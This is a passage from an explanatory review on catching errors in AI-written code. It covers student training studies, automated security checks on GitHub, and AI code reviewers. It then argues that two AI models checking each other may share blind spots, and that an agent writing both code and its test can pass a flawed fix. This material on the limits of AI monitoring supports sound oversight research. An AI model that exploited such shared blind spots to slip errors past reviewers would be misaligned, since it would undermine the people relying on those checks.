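It is unclear whether the effects of training last. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) studied software students who kept a journal that prompted them to think about verifying AI output, and acknowledges that they may behave differently without the journal. *AI-Assisted Code Review as a Scaffold for Code Quality and Self-Regulated Learning* (2026) followed students for a semester in each of two years. The students acted on 32% of an AI reviewer's suggestions in the first year and 33% in the second. The paper interprets this as selective trust, but the rate alone doesn't show that students chose the right suggestions.

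Trials of such training with working engineers seem to be rare. People who had to explain AI-written code before adding it were better at repairing a program afterwards, but that experiment tested novices.

### Leaving the checking to machines

If people are poor at staying vigilant, another option is to rely less on them to catch errors. A computer can run the same test on every change without getting tired, and once someone has written the test, each run takes almost no effort. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* argues that people shouldn't have to do checks that a system can do mechanically, and that the system should show them what remains uncertain.

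*The Effectiveness of Security Interventions on GitHub* examined automated checks on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Across the histories of more than 50,000 projects, security alerts, security updates and code scanning all improved security, although by very different amounts. The researchers inferred these effects from changes over time, so other events may explain some of the improvement. But unlike most experiments on human checking, the study covered years of ordinary work.

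AI reviewers have also done well. The best agent in Yang and colleagues' test found 64.2% of the bugs that human reviewers had missed. Automatic screening blocked far more dangerous commands than Claude Code's testers refused.

*Rethinking Software Engineering for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) cites an experiment with 151 professional developers to argue that reliable software depends on the testing and review around an AI model. Developers who used AI finished about 31% faster. Other developers later extended the code without using AI, and had no more trouble with AI-assisted code than with code written without AI. The argument is plausible, but the experiment is weak support for it because it compared AI with no AI rather than different levels of testing.

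A second check helps more when it misses different errors from the first. Suppose an engineer catches 60% of errors and an AI reviewer catches 70%. If their misses are unrelated, only 12% of errors get through (0.4 × 0.3). If the reviewer misses only errors that she would miss too, 30% get through, and her check adds nothing.

Two AI models may be especially likely to miss the same errors, because they learned from much of the same material. One of the students interviewed by Cassee and colleagues used a second AI model to check the first, but the second model "kept giving similar answers". Churilov found the same problem with invented package names.

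Errors can also spread when one agent builds on another's work. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that links a small change to the wrong problem report. If the programmer approves the link without checking it, the mistake passes to later stages of the review.

Tests have the same weakness if an agent writes both the code and the test. Suppose the agent removes the time zone from a token's expiry time and tests the fix on a machine set to UTC. The test will pass every time it runs there because the code and the test share the same wrong assumption.

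Automation may also take away the practice that reviewers need. Agarwal and colleagues analysed 3,100 opinions, which conflict on whether fully automated review makes code better or safer. The researchers propose, based on these opinions, that fully automated review would erode reviewers' skill, while AI that only assists reviewers could improve it. Both ideas still need testing. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) lists automation bias and reviewer fatigue as subjects for future research, along with whether having AI review AI-written code helps.

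An engineer can combine cognitive forcing with automation by writing a test before she asks the assistant. For example, the test could check that the service rejects a token that expired ten minutes ago when the machine is set to New York time. She would have to decide what a correct answer must do before seeing the AI's, and the test would run again after every later change. None of these trials tested this approach, and it would work only if she knew enough about time zones to think of the test.
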